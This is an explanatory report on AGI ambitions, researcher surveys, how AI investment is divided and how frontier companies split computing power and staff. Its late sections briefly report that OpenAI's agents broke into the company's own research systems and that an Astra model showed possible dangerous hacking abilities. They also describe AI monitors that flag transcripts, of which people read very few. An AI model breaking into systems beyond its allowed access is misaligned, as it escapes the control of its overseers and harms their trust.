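The list shows the variety of approaches better than the amount of effort, because the projects differ so much in size. Several university teams were developing cognitive architectures (computer models of the overall structure of a mind), including Soar at the University of Michigan and ACT-R at Carnegie Mellon University. Cyc, a company project that began in 1984, relied on an enormous store of hand-written knowledge about the everyday world. Marcus Hutter's AIXI started from a mathematical theory of an ideal intelligent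 agent, though by 2020 Hutter was on leave at DeepMind. Treating "AGI research" as another name for large language models leaves out all of these projects, although they make up a small share of the total effort.

### Who states the aim now

Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence were founded after the 2020 survey, so a new count would have to start with the companies that train or hope to train the most capable models.

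OpenAI names AGI in its charter, and Altman restated the mission this year. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a 2023 survey of experts, describes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as all having the stated goal of building AGI. That is a fair summary of what these companies are doing, but their formal missions differ. Google DeepMind's is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Anthropic's is to help the world make a safe transition through "transformative AI", and a company could in principle have that mission without building such AI itself.

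Some organisations also use "superintelligence" in their names. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only product. In 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, grouped its main AI teams under the name Meta Superintelligence Labs. Elon Musk's xAI launched in 2023 with the aim of understanding the universe, so a count based strictly on mission statements would wrongly exclude it. Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek names AGI as its goal, and Fitzgerald and colleagues had already included the AI research groups of Baidu and Tencent in their 2020 list.

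These companies' leaders talk about AGI more freely than the companies do in their mission statements. *Expert Survey (2025)*, a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, quotes two remarks from that year. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, thought AGI was "probably three to five years away". Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI".

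Hassabis was making a forecast, which someone with no wish to build AGI could also make, and Altman was making a claim about ability, so neither remark states a purpose. A formal mission is better evidence of an organisation's purpose, since it is meant to last and employees can hold their managers to it, though an executive's remark may be better evidence of what the company expects to happen soon. A careful count would record missions and remarks separately.

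Neither is entirely reliable, because a company can gain from exaggerating its interest in AGI. Doing so may attract investors and ambitious researchers, and may impress governments. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the US government under both Biden and Trump has used investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to push American firms ahead in a "race to AGI". If that is right, a firm has a good reason to say it is pursuing AGI.

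Companies may also have reasons to keep quiet about pursuing general intelligence. Talk of superintelligence can alarm the public and attract regulators, and it may not interest a customer such as a bank that wants software to process loan applications. Some companies stay out of public view entirely while they develop their first product. Fitzgerald and colleagues found one AGI company, Sanctuary AI, that described itself as being in "stealth mode" but had a public presence.

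Of the 72 projects in 2020, 45 belonged to for-profit companies, but only three projects said they wanted to make a profit, while 38 said they wanted to benefit humanity. Some of the companies may have meant it, and three explicitly rejected profit as a goal. But it is hard to believe that only three hoped to make money, so the public statements probably leave out some of the projects' motives.

### How many people this involves

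Headcounts give a better idea of scale, and the size classes from 2020 allow a rough calculation. Suppose that every project outside the largest class had as many full-time staff as its class allowed:

(30 × 5) + (23 × 15) + (13 × 30) + (2 × 50) = 985

On that generous assumption, 68 of the 72 projects had fewer than 1,000 people in total. OpenAI alone now has about 4,500 employees. The comparison is loose because the researchers also considered funding and publications when they judged a project's size, and many of OpenAI's employees sell products or run the company instead of doing research. But even if only a quarter of OpenAI's staff worked on its models, they would outnumber the combined staff of those 68 projects.

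The number of people who work on making advanced systems safe is much harder to establish, because companies don't have to publish it and can define a "safety" team almost however they like. One company might include everyone who blocks abusive users, while another might include only researchers who study whether a model could deceive its makers. Two companies doing the same work could therefore report very different numbers.

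Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded whether projects did any safety work. In 2020, 18 of the 72 projects had dedicated efforts on AGI safety, another 12 acknowledged the issue without such efforts, and four dismissed it. For the remaining 38, the researchers found too little information to judge. Some of the people running those 38 projects may have cared about safety without saying so publicly, so neglect of safety may have been less widespread than it appears from these figures. Five of the 13 projects based purely at universities had acknowledged the issue or done something about it, compared with 19 of the 42 based purely at companies.

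The typical project had no safety programme, but the typical AGI researcher would have worked somewhere that had one if the 18 active projects included most of the people in the field.

### What researchers think the field should pursue

The people who run AI companies are a small part of the field, and other researchers may not share their goal. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, surveyed its community for its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote chapters on 17 topics, including AGI, and the survey covered the same topics (AAAI, 2025).

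Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. The respondents are therefore a very different group from the staff of a frontier AI company.

Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, such as robots. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, they numbered between about 150 and 260. Who they were matters more than how many there were, since people who choose to answer questions about AGI may be unusually excited by it or unusually tired of it.

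The survey asked respondents to choose between two priorities. Designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit was preferred by 77%, and the direct pursuit of AGI by 23%. Those who chose the first option don't necessarily oppose building AGI, since a researcher who badly wants AGI could still think it not worth having if its balance of risk and benefit were unacceptable. The result suggests that most respondents don't want the field to pursue AGI as directly as possible.

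In the best-known result, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about scaling current approaches in general, though people often shorten the result to "three-quarters of researchers think language models won't lead to AGI". A respondent could think that bigger versions of today's systems will fall short but that today's systems plus one or two new ideas would succeed.

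Many respondents seem to have thought the missing ingredient was symbolic AI, the older tradition in which programs work with explicit facts and rules, unlike networks that learn patterns from data. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons as well as people. AAAI notes that 79% of this group considered reasoning relevant to their own research, so some of them were in effect calling for more of the kind of work they do.

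The answers are also at least a year and a half old, and companies have released far more capable models since. Some of the 76% may have changed their minds, or they may have decided that the progress came from new training methods and so doesn't count as scaling. The question is loose enough that people on either side could claim the newer models proved them right.

Researchers can doubt that current approaches will lead to AGI and still expect it to be built. In a different survey of researchers, reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. The question gave no date, so someone who expects AGI in 300 years could agree. In the same survey, about 40% said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said it should.

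*Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, an article from the news site The Decoder, reports that 70% of the AAAI respondents opposed halting AGI research until safety mechanisms are in place, though someone can oppose a halt and still prefer to go more slowly. *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, on the technology site RTInsights, describes this majority as a mixture of people who don't support a halt and people who think nobody could enforce one. A researcher in the second group might welcome a halt if every country would keep to it.

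According to The Decoder, 82% of respondents also thought that the public should control AGI systems that private companies develop, although most opposed a halt to the research. The typical respondent seems to have been much more comfortable with the research than with leaving AGI under the control of whoever develops it first.

### Should AGI be the goal at all?

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that the field should drop AGI as its guiding goal because that goal makes AI research worse now. The argument doesn't depend on AGI being impossible or dangerous.

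Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that make it harder to set good research goals, and they argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. Two concern the quality of the science. The first is that researchers who use the same term can believe they agree on a goal when they don't, as the incompatible definitions compared earlier suggest. The second is that a vague goal is hard to test, so weak experiments can pass as progress towards it.

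Two more traps concern how a goal comes to dominate. People may present AGI as a neutral technical target, although deciding which abilities count as intelligence, and whose work a machine should be able to do, involves values. A goal can also win because it attracts money and attention rather than on its merits. Another trap is that the promise of a general system lets developers put off awkward questions about what a product is for and how to tell whether it works. The last is that a goal set by a small group shuts out people from other disciplines and communities.

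They want the field to pursue many specific scientific, engineering and social goals instead of AGI. A team would then have to name the problem it wants to solve, and outsiders could check whether it had succeeded.

The best reply starts from what general systems have already done, most obviously in translation. If one system can help with many problems, including some that nobody thought to list, working on them one at a time may be wasteful. On this view, AGI is worth pursuing because it would serve nearly all the specific goals that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues prefer. Defenders can also answer the complaint about vagueness by making the goal more precise, as Morris and colleagues tried to do with their levels of generality and performance.

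This is a good argument for making systems more general, but it doesn't fully justify pursuing AGI. A developer can widen what a model does because hospitals, schools and laboratories need it to do more, without making human-level intelligence the goal. AlphaFold is also evidence against the argument, since it is one of the most useful scientific tools that AI has produced and it does only one thing. Defining AGI better also wouldn't address the complaint that too few people chose it.

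Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field does need a single goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings". This goal is harder to object to than AGI but no easier to measure. Almost every AI company already claims to pursue it, including those that plan to do so by building AGI.

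## How is investment in AI divided?

General-purpose AI accounts for a much larger share of investment than of research papers. In the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone raised almost a third of the world's venture capital, which is money invested in young private companies in exchange for part-ownership. But the largest share of the money pays for data centres, and nobody can confidently divide that spending between general-purpose AI and practical applications, because companies use the same computers to develop general-purpose models and to run them for customers' practical tasks.

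### Four flows of money

"Investment in AI" can mean any of four things:

- Private investment is money that outside investors put into AI companies, much of it venture capital.
- Capital spending is what companies pay for things that last for years. For the large technology companies, this now means mostly chips and data centres.
- Companies' own research budgets pay for researchers' salaries and the computing they use.
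- Public research funding comes from governments, often through universities.

Adding the four together counts some money more than once. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a company that develops AI models. The developer spends $8 billion of it renting computers for research, and the cloud company that owns them uses that $8 billion to build another data centre. The records will show $10 billion of private investment, $8 billion of research spending and $8 billion of capital spending, a total of $26 billion from the original $10 billion.

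If the new data centre contains $5 billion of the chip maker's chips, half of the chip maker's investment has also come back as sales. Those sales are real, but they are weaker evidence of demand than sales to a customer spending its own money, because the chip maker helped to pay for them.

In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. More recently, Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Meta planned to issue $95 billion of securities with support from the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. If the chip makers put in their own money, some of it could return to them as orders. Meta is raising the money to help pay for its data centres, so adding the $95 billion to Meta's capital spending would count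 much of it twice.

Acquisitions cause a similar problem, because the money mostly goes to the acquired company's previous owners and pays for no new research. Stanford HAI puts total corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion for 2025, but $214.4 billion of that was mergers and acquisitions. The $344.7 billion of private investment within the total is a better guide to what AI companies had to spend.

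### Private investment by area

Stanford HAI divides most of that $344.7 billion among 25 areas. The table below groups them by how clearly they belong to applied work.

| Areas | Investment in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.2 billion | 42% |
| 19 areas with a particular use, such as healthcare, retail and self-driving vehicles | $108.4 billion | 31% |
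| Data management, cloud computing, AI agents, chips and quantum computing | $57.4 billion | 17% |
| Outside the 25 areas | $35.7 billion | 10% |

The first row is a single category in the original data, but it includes companies that train frontier models and may also include companies that rent out computers to hospitals. Stanford HAI warns against treating the category as a precise measure of any one of its parts. The third row is also hard to classify, since a firm that cleans up companies' data may be helping a bank detect fraud or a developer train its next model.

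Investment is divided very differently from papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory counted about 50% more papers on medicine than on large language models. But healthcare, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology together received $27.2 billion of investment, less than a fifth of what went to infrastructure, models, research and governance.

Another way to divide the total is by technology. Stanford HAI assigns $170.9 billion, or nearly half, to companies in generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts the share much lower, at 14%, or $35.3 billion of the $258.7 billion of venture capital it counts for AI firms in 2025.

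The two totals differ partly because the OECD counts only venture capital, but that can't explain why one figure for generative AI is nearly five times the other. According to Stanford HAI's timeline, OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025, which is more than the OECD records for all generative AI firms worldwide. The OECD must have put some or all of that round in another category or left it out. It classifies firms by their categories in a commercial database and by keywords in descriptions of their business. Its largest category, "IT infrastructure and hosting", has $109.3 billion and may well include some model developers. Investors also pay for very large rounds in instalments, so two databases can record the same deal in different years.

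Labels can also make investment in general systems look like investment in applications. Struta (2025) reported for S&P Global that investors put $73.6 billion into "GenAI application startups" in the first three quarters of 2025, but that figure includes OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The share that goes to model developers

Looking at which companies received the money is safer than relying on the categories. The three largest venture rounds in the world in the third quarter of 2025 all went to developers of general-purpose models, according to The Star's *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025). Anthropic raised $13 billion, xAI $5.3 billion and the French company Mistral AI $2 billion. Together, these rounds made up about 21% of all venture funding that quarter and about 45% of AI venture funding.

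AlgeriaTech's *The numbers behind the concentration story* reports that in 2025, $88.9 billion went to "foundational AI", a category used by the funding database Crunchbase. That is about 21% of all venture capital, if the OECD's total is the right comparison, and about 34% of AI venture capital.

The share has risen a lot in 2026. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), which uses data from the research firm CB Insights, gives these totals for January to September:

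| | Amount raised | Share of all venture funding | Share of AI funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $132 billion | 19% | 27% |
| Anthropic | $95 billion | 14% | 19% |
| All AI companies | $495.5 billion | 71% | 100% |
| All companies | $698.3 billion | 100% | |

These figures are minimums for general-purpose AI because they leave out smaller developers. Adding xAI's $20 billion first-quarter round, $5 billion for Safe Superintelligence and $3.5 billion for Mistral raises the developers' share to about 37% of all venture funding and just over half of AI funding.

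A few deals account for most of this. OpenAI, Anthropic and the driverless taxi company Waymo together took 83% of the world's venture funding in February 2026, according to *February was the biggest month in venture history* (Lazarus, 2026). In the CB Insights data, the average deal so far this year was worth $49.8 million, but the median was only $3.4 million. Applied products may well account for most deals, even though they don't receive most of the money.

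Shares like these also depend on who is counting. For the third quarter of 2026, International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) uses Crunchbase's figures, in which AI companies raised $102 billion, or 64% of all venture funding. CB Insights found almost the same amount for AI, $103.3 billion, but that was only 55% of its total, which was $28 billion higher. CB Insights seems to define the market broadly, since one of its largest European deals was $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club.

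Figures for recent months also change, because some deals enter databases late. The Star reported total funding of $97 billion for the third quarter of 2025. A year later, National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026) gave $104 billion for that 2025 quarter, using the same database.

### Capital spending

The biggest sums are in capital spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks what Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft expect to spend in 2026.

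| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Four companies plan to spend about twice as much in 2026 as private investors put into all AI companies in 2025. They have already spent over $515 billion of that. Microsoft has cut its plan by $5 billion since July, but Fitzgerald attributes the cut to other firms delivering capacity late, so it doesn't suggest that Microsoft wants less.

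Not all of this spending is on AI, although journalists often describe it that way, as The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) does. Amazon's capital spending also pays for warehouses, and all four companies had large data centres long before ChatGPT, for services such as email, online shopping and web search. Still, Finance.ua reports that most of the $207 billion they spent in the third quarter went on chips and sites for servers. They spent $113 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, and AI is the only likely explanation for an 83% increase.

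Some of this money now comes from outside the companies. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more in that quarter than their businesses brought in, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta are selling securities to help cover the shortfall. Capital spending used to be fairly easy to separate from investors' money, but the two increasingly overlap.

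### Companies' research budgets

Published company research budgets reveal little about how AI investment is divided, though they ought to be the most relevant figures. Alphabet's annual report for 2024 shows about $49 billion of research and development, and Meta's shows about $44 billion. Neither report separates AI from other research, so the totals include work on phone software and virtual-reality headsets. They also combine the costs of applied AI work, such as using machine learning to improve the ranking of advertisements, with the costs of developing frontier models.

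OpenAI and Anthropic have not had to publish accounts in the same way, so outsiders rely on estimates. Stanford HAI reproduces estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which put spending on computing in 2025 at about $16.3 billion for OpenAI and $6.8 billion for Anthropic. These figures overstate research budgets by including the cost of running models for customers, but they also leave out salaries. Most of the spending is rent for cloud computing, which cloud companies receive as income and then spend on data centres. Adding the cloud companies' spending to these figures would therefore count some of the same money twice, as in the earlier example.

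Companies that aren't classed as AI firms also invest in AI without raising venture capital. For example, a supermarket chain might pay its own staff to build a forecasting tool. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related investment of all kinds within the European Union could have reached €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times the venture capital that AI firms raised worldwide that year. The estimate is an upper figure from a new method, so it needs a lot of caution. But if it is even roughly right, venture capital data leave out most AI investment, and the missing part is probably more applied.

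### Public funding

Governments often announce AI programmes, but these are hard to compare because some are research grants, some are purchases of computers, and others are stakes in companies.

The US National Science Foundation funds a network of National AI Research Institutes led by universities. In July 2025 it announced $100 million in funding for work on subjects such as mental health, new materials and drug development. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform to speed up scientific discovery. Both programs' stated aims are mainly applied, although the Genesis platform relies on large general models.

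The European Commission says it aims to put about €1 billion a year into AI through two programmes, Horizon Europe for research and Digital Europe for putting technology to use. Its much larger InvestAI initiative, announced in February 2025, had a headline figure of €200 billion, but about €150 billion of that was pledges from private companies and investors. Adding the full amount to private investment would count those pledges twice if companies carry them out. The initiative also includes €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", data centres big enough to train very large models, which is in effect public support for general-purpose AI.

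In January 2025 the British government promised to increase the public computing power it offers AI researchers twentyfold by 2030, and later that year it allocated £2 billion to its wider plan for AI. Researchers can use the computers for whatever their projects need, from climate models to work on language models, so the purpose of the spending doesn't show how much will go to practical applications and how much to general systems.

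China's public money mostly reaches companies through "guidance funds", state investment funds that try to make a profit while serving the government's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. In March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies. Its "AI Plus" policy, from August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, science, consumer products and public services. The policy is one of the clearest statements by any large government that it wants practical applications, but the guidance funds can also back developers of general-purpose models.

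Private investment in Chinese AI companies was $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. Stanford HAI's investment data leave out government-backed funding such as China's guidance funds, so the real gap is probably smaller.

### Calculating the general share

Most AI investments support both general and applied work, so a counter has to give each one a weight. The weight is the part of the investment assigned to general-purpose systems, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it. The general share of a set of investments is then:

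general share = sum of (weight × amount) / sum of amounts

The division of AI investment depends heavily on how funding rounds are weighted, because a few rounds are so large. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30 billion, xAI $20 billion and Waymo $16 billion, according to a Crunchbase analysis republished by CryptoRank (2026). These four rounds, the largest of the quarter, totaled $188 billion, nearly 65% of the world's venture funding in that period.

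The table applies three rules to companies. The first gives a company a weight of 1 if its stated mission names AGI or superintelligence. The second is based on the planned use of the money, and the third on the kind of product the company mainly sells.

| Recipient | Amount | Weight by mission | Weight by planned use | Weight by products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $122 billion | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
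| Anthropic | $30 billion | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| xAI | $20 billion | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Waymo | $16 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General share | | 65% | 46% | 91% |

For planned use, for example, the calculation is:

(0.5 × 122 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 + 0 × 16) / 188 = 86 / 188 ≈ 46%

The weights of 0.5 are assumptions, because a developer that raises billions typically promises to spend the money on research, products and infrastructure without saying how much will go to each. The general share would be 23% if a quarter of the three developers' money went towards making their models more capable, and 69% if three-quarters did.

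The mission rule depends on exact wording, though it looks more objective. Anthropic and xAI get a weight of 0 because their formal missions don't mention AGI. Counting Anthropic's "transformative AI" as equivalent to AGI would raise the share from 65% to 81%, and adding xAI would raise it to 91%.

Classifying by product is the easiest of the three methods, because anyone can check what a company sells. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sell access to general-purpose models, and Waymo sells rides. But this rule assigns all of OpenAI's money to general systems, including whatever it spends on advertising or customer support.

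AlgeriaTech notes that Waymo is in Crunchbase's "foundational AI" category. Giving Waymo a weight of 0 still seems safe, but if everything in that category counted, all four companies would qualify and the share would be 100%. AlgeriaTech gives the category's first-quarter total as $178 billion, although these four rounds alone add up to $188 billion. The total most likely includes an earlier figure for OpenAI's round, which stood at $110 billion when Lazarus wrote about it in early March.

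These were the biggest rounds of the quarter, so they are weak evidence about the average AI company. The same formula can give a rough limit for the general share of all private investment in 2025. If the 19 areas with a particular use get a weight of 0 and everything else gets a weight of 1, the general share is 69%. If only the category of infrastructure, models, research and governance gets a weight of 1, the share is 42%, and leaving out the parts of that category unrelated to general-purpose models would lower it further. A sensible guess is around the middle of that range or below it, but the data don't allow a more exact estimate.

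### Why data centres resist assignment

The formula works badly for capital spending because there is no good way to choose the weight. A company might use the same data-centre chip to train a new model at night and to answer customers' questions about parcels the next day. It records the cost when it buys the chip, before anyone knows how much the chip will be used for each purpose over the several years it lasts.

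The owner of a data centre is often not the one using it. Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, with quarterly sales of $46 billion, according to Finance.ua. Its customers include Anthropic, which uses Amazon's chips to train frontier models, and many firms that use the same service to run a website or a payroll system. Amazon gives a single figure for its planned capital spending on all of them.

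An hourly record of what each chip does would help show how investment is divided, but training and use have become harder to tell apart. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the good attempts. During those attempts, the chips do much the same work as when they serve customers. Developers can also learn from how customers use their products, so a chip that serves customers today may help improve the next model.

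The choice of weight matters a lot because the sums are so large. The middle of the four companies' range is $730 billion. If 30% of that is for developing general-purpose systems, the amount is $219 billion, and if 70% is, it is $511 billion. The $292 billion difference is more than all the venture capital that the OECD counted for AI firms in 2025.

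## How do the leading AI companies divide computing power and staff?

Nobody can confidently break down all spending on data centres, but there are estimates for a few companies. OpenAI spent roughly three-quarters of its computing budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Most of the research spending went on experiments, and only a small part went on training the models it released. Staff are harder to count because companies rarely publish how many people work on research, products or safety.

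### What the computers do

A frontier AI company uses computing power in four main ways. Its researchers do experiments, which include testing ideas on smaller models, generating artificial training data and sometimes training a large model that they never release. The company does a final training run to produce the version it releases. It then runs that model each time a customer asks a question, which is called inference. It also runs its own AI agents, which write code and look after experiments for its staff.

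Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending on computing in 2024. The table has no row for internal agents, which probably cost very little that year.

| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and other research | About $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Final training runs of released models | About $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Serving customers | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The totals come from documents that OpenAI gave to investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw, so they include forecasts for the last three months of the year. OpenAI spread the cost of research computing over "multiple years" and listed one year's share, $1 billion. Epoch AI assumed two years and therefore counted $2 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the full figure was $3 billion, and final runs took 8% of research and development spending instead of about 10%.

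The cost of the final runs is Epoch AI's own estimate and is much less certain. For a model called GPT-4.5, it assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 chips, running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Taking all the low values and then all the high ones gives:

40,000 × 90 × 24 × $1.50 ≈ $130 million

100,000 × 165 × 24 × $3 ≈ $1.19 billion

The true figure is probably between the two extremes. Even the higher one is less than a quarter of the $5 billion spent on research and development, so experiments almost certainly cost far more than final runs. The share for customers is less certain, because it leaves out what Microsoft paid to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot.

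Because OpenAI could have been unusual, it helps to look at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both disclosed their research computing costs when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those costs with estimates for the models the companies had released.

| Company | Period | Research and development computing | Share for final runs |
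|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has already worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's higher share depends on its Hailuo video models, without which it would be about 12%, with a plausible range of 6% to 24%. Estimates this uncertain, from only three companies, can't show whether the expectation is right. The figures also measure spending rather than calculations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix bugs or wait for results, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the cost.

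More recent figures show a larger share of computing going to customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing that year, which would put each half at about $8 billion. Spending on serving customers had risen about 4.5-fold in a year, and research spending about 1.6-fold.

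Estimates for the other frontier companies mostly cover total computing power. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (a standard Nvidia chip), compared with 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's superintelligence group and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its computing power between its AI lab, cloud customers and other services. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI concluded that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers, which is another reason not to count all capital spending on data centres as work on general AI.

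Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Epoch AI's outside estimate for 2025 had been $6.8 billion. These totals don't show how much of the money went to research.

Companies can also reassign chips within a week, which an annual average doesn't show. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its newest model, Astra, after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the number of chips used for reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good attempts at problems) fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The increase offset about 85% of the loss. Those percentages imply that Astra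 had been using about a quarter of these chips, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

### The growth of internal agents

The fastest change seems to be in the computing that companies use to run agents for themselves. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding inference, which means running coding agents for its own use, had grown 100-fold in six months. The figure first appeared in *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a new family of models, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) highlight it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

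The hundredfold increase may be less dramatic than it sounds, because OpenAI gave neither the starting share nor the final one. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. If it reached 5%, for example, it started at 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any company spends on running AI for research, and they assume the amount is still small compared with spending on salaries and experiments.

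Over the same six months, OpenAI's internal use of agents, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), grew only about 22-fold. The token figure may have grown less because it also covers other departments, or because newer models use more computing power per token. OpenAI warns that these figures show adoption and don't measure research progress on their own.

By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of agent work a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

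OpenAI also reported 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day a person worked in its research organisation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 5.7 by November. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so an agent that runs for 24 hours counts as three workdays even if it achieves nothing.

AI agents that do research may never need most of a company's computing power. *Compute Forecast*, part of the well-known AI 2027 scenario for rapid AI progress, predicts that the leading company will use only 5–10% of its computing power to run the AIs that automate its research, and 35% for their experiments. The forecast is speculative, but it shows why even a very large increase in agents needn't crowd out experiments.

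### What the companies reveal about staff

No estimate of how companies divide their staff is as good as Epoch AI's estimate for computing power. OpenAI says in a post about an internal tool that more than 3,500 people in engineering, product and research use its data platform, but doesn't say how many belong to each group. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, but warn that the number of researchers may not have grown at the same rate.

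Even a published number of researchers would need careful reading. OpenAI's figures count everyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build computing infrastructure. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to report researchers and engineers separately, and by seniority. That would help, but classifying some staff would still require judgment, because an engineer who makes a model run faster helps both researchers and customers.

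Safety work is at least as hard to measure. In a rare disclosure, OpenAI said that between 20 July and 6 August 2026, most of the chips it used for Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments were running tests of safety and security improvements. But those weeks were exceptional because they came after OpenAI's agents had broken into its own research systems, so they are little guide to a normal month.

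Software now also does much of the checking. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. A count of safety staff would leave out nearly all of this monitoring and would not show how well it works.

### How product work and general work feed each other

Products and general research mostly use the same models at frontier companies, so it is hard even in principle to divide a company's effort between them. Three links connect the two, and the evidence is much better for some links than for others.

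The first link is that revenue from products helps pay for research. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent nearly twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.3 billion, more than thirteen times as much, and computing took about 55% of it. Its operating loss was $693 million, so customers were paying for nearly all of its ordinary costs, including research. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, writes in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) that revenue from growing use pays for more research, and that one investment in model research supports many products. She was making the case for OpenAI as a business, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that revenue does fund research in this way.

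Investors still pay for a lot of training, though. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment finances most spending at AI companies. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, equal to 80% of all the money it had ever raised. Part of the link therefore depends on investors' expectations, as they pay for a model today because they think customers will pay for it later.

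Customers also supply data and tests, but the evidence on this is thin. Friar writes that customers' needs help guide research. Before fully releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran a limited preview in which outside partners probed the model's safeguards, and it used their findings to strengthen those safeguards. Neither example shows how much customers' use improves the underlying model. Cunningham and colleagues' theory includes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more data and that data improves the AI, but they found hardly any estimates of what companies spend on data.

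In the clearest example of commercial use supplying data for developing a general-purpose model, the data went to a competitor. Denain and Wu recount Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, to train its own.

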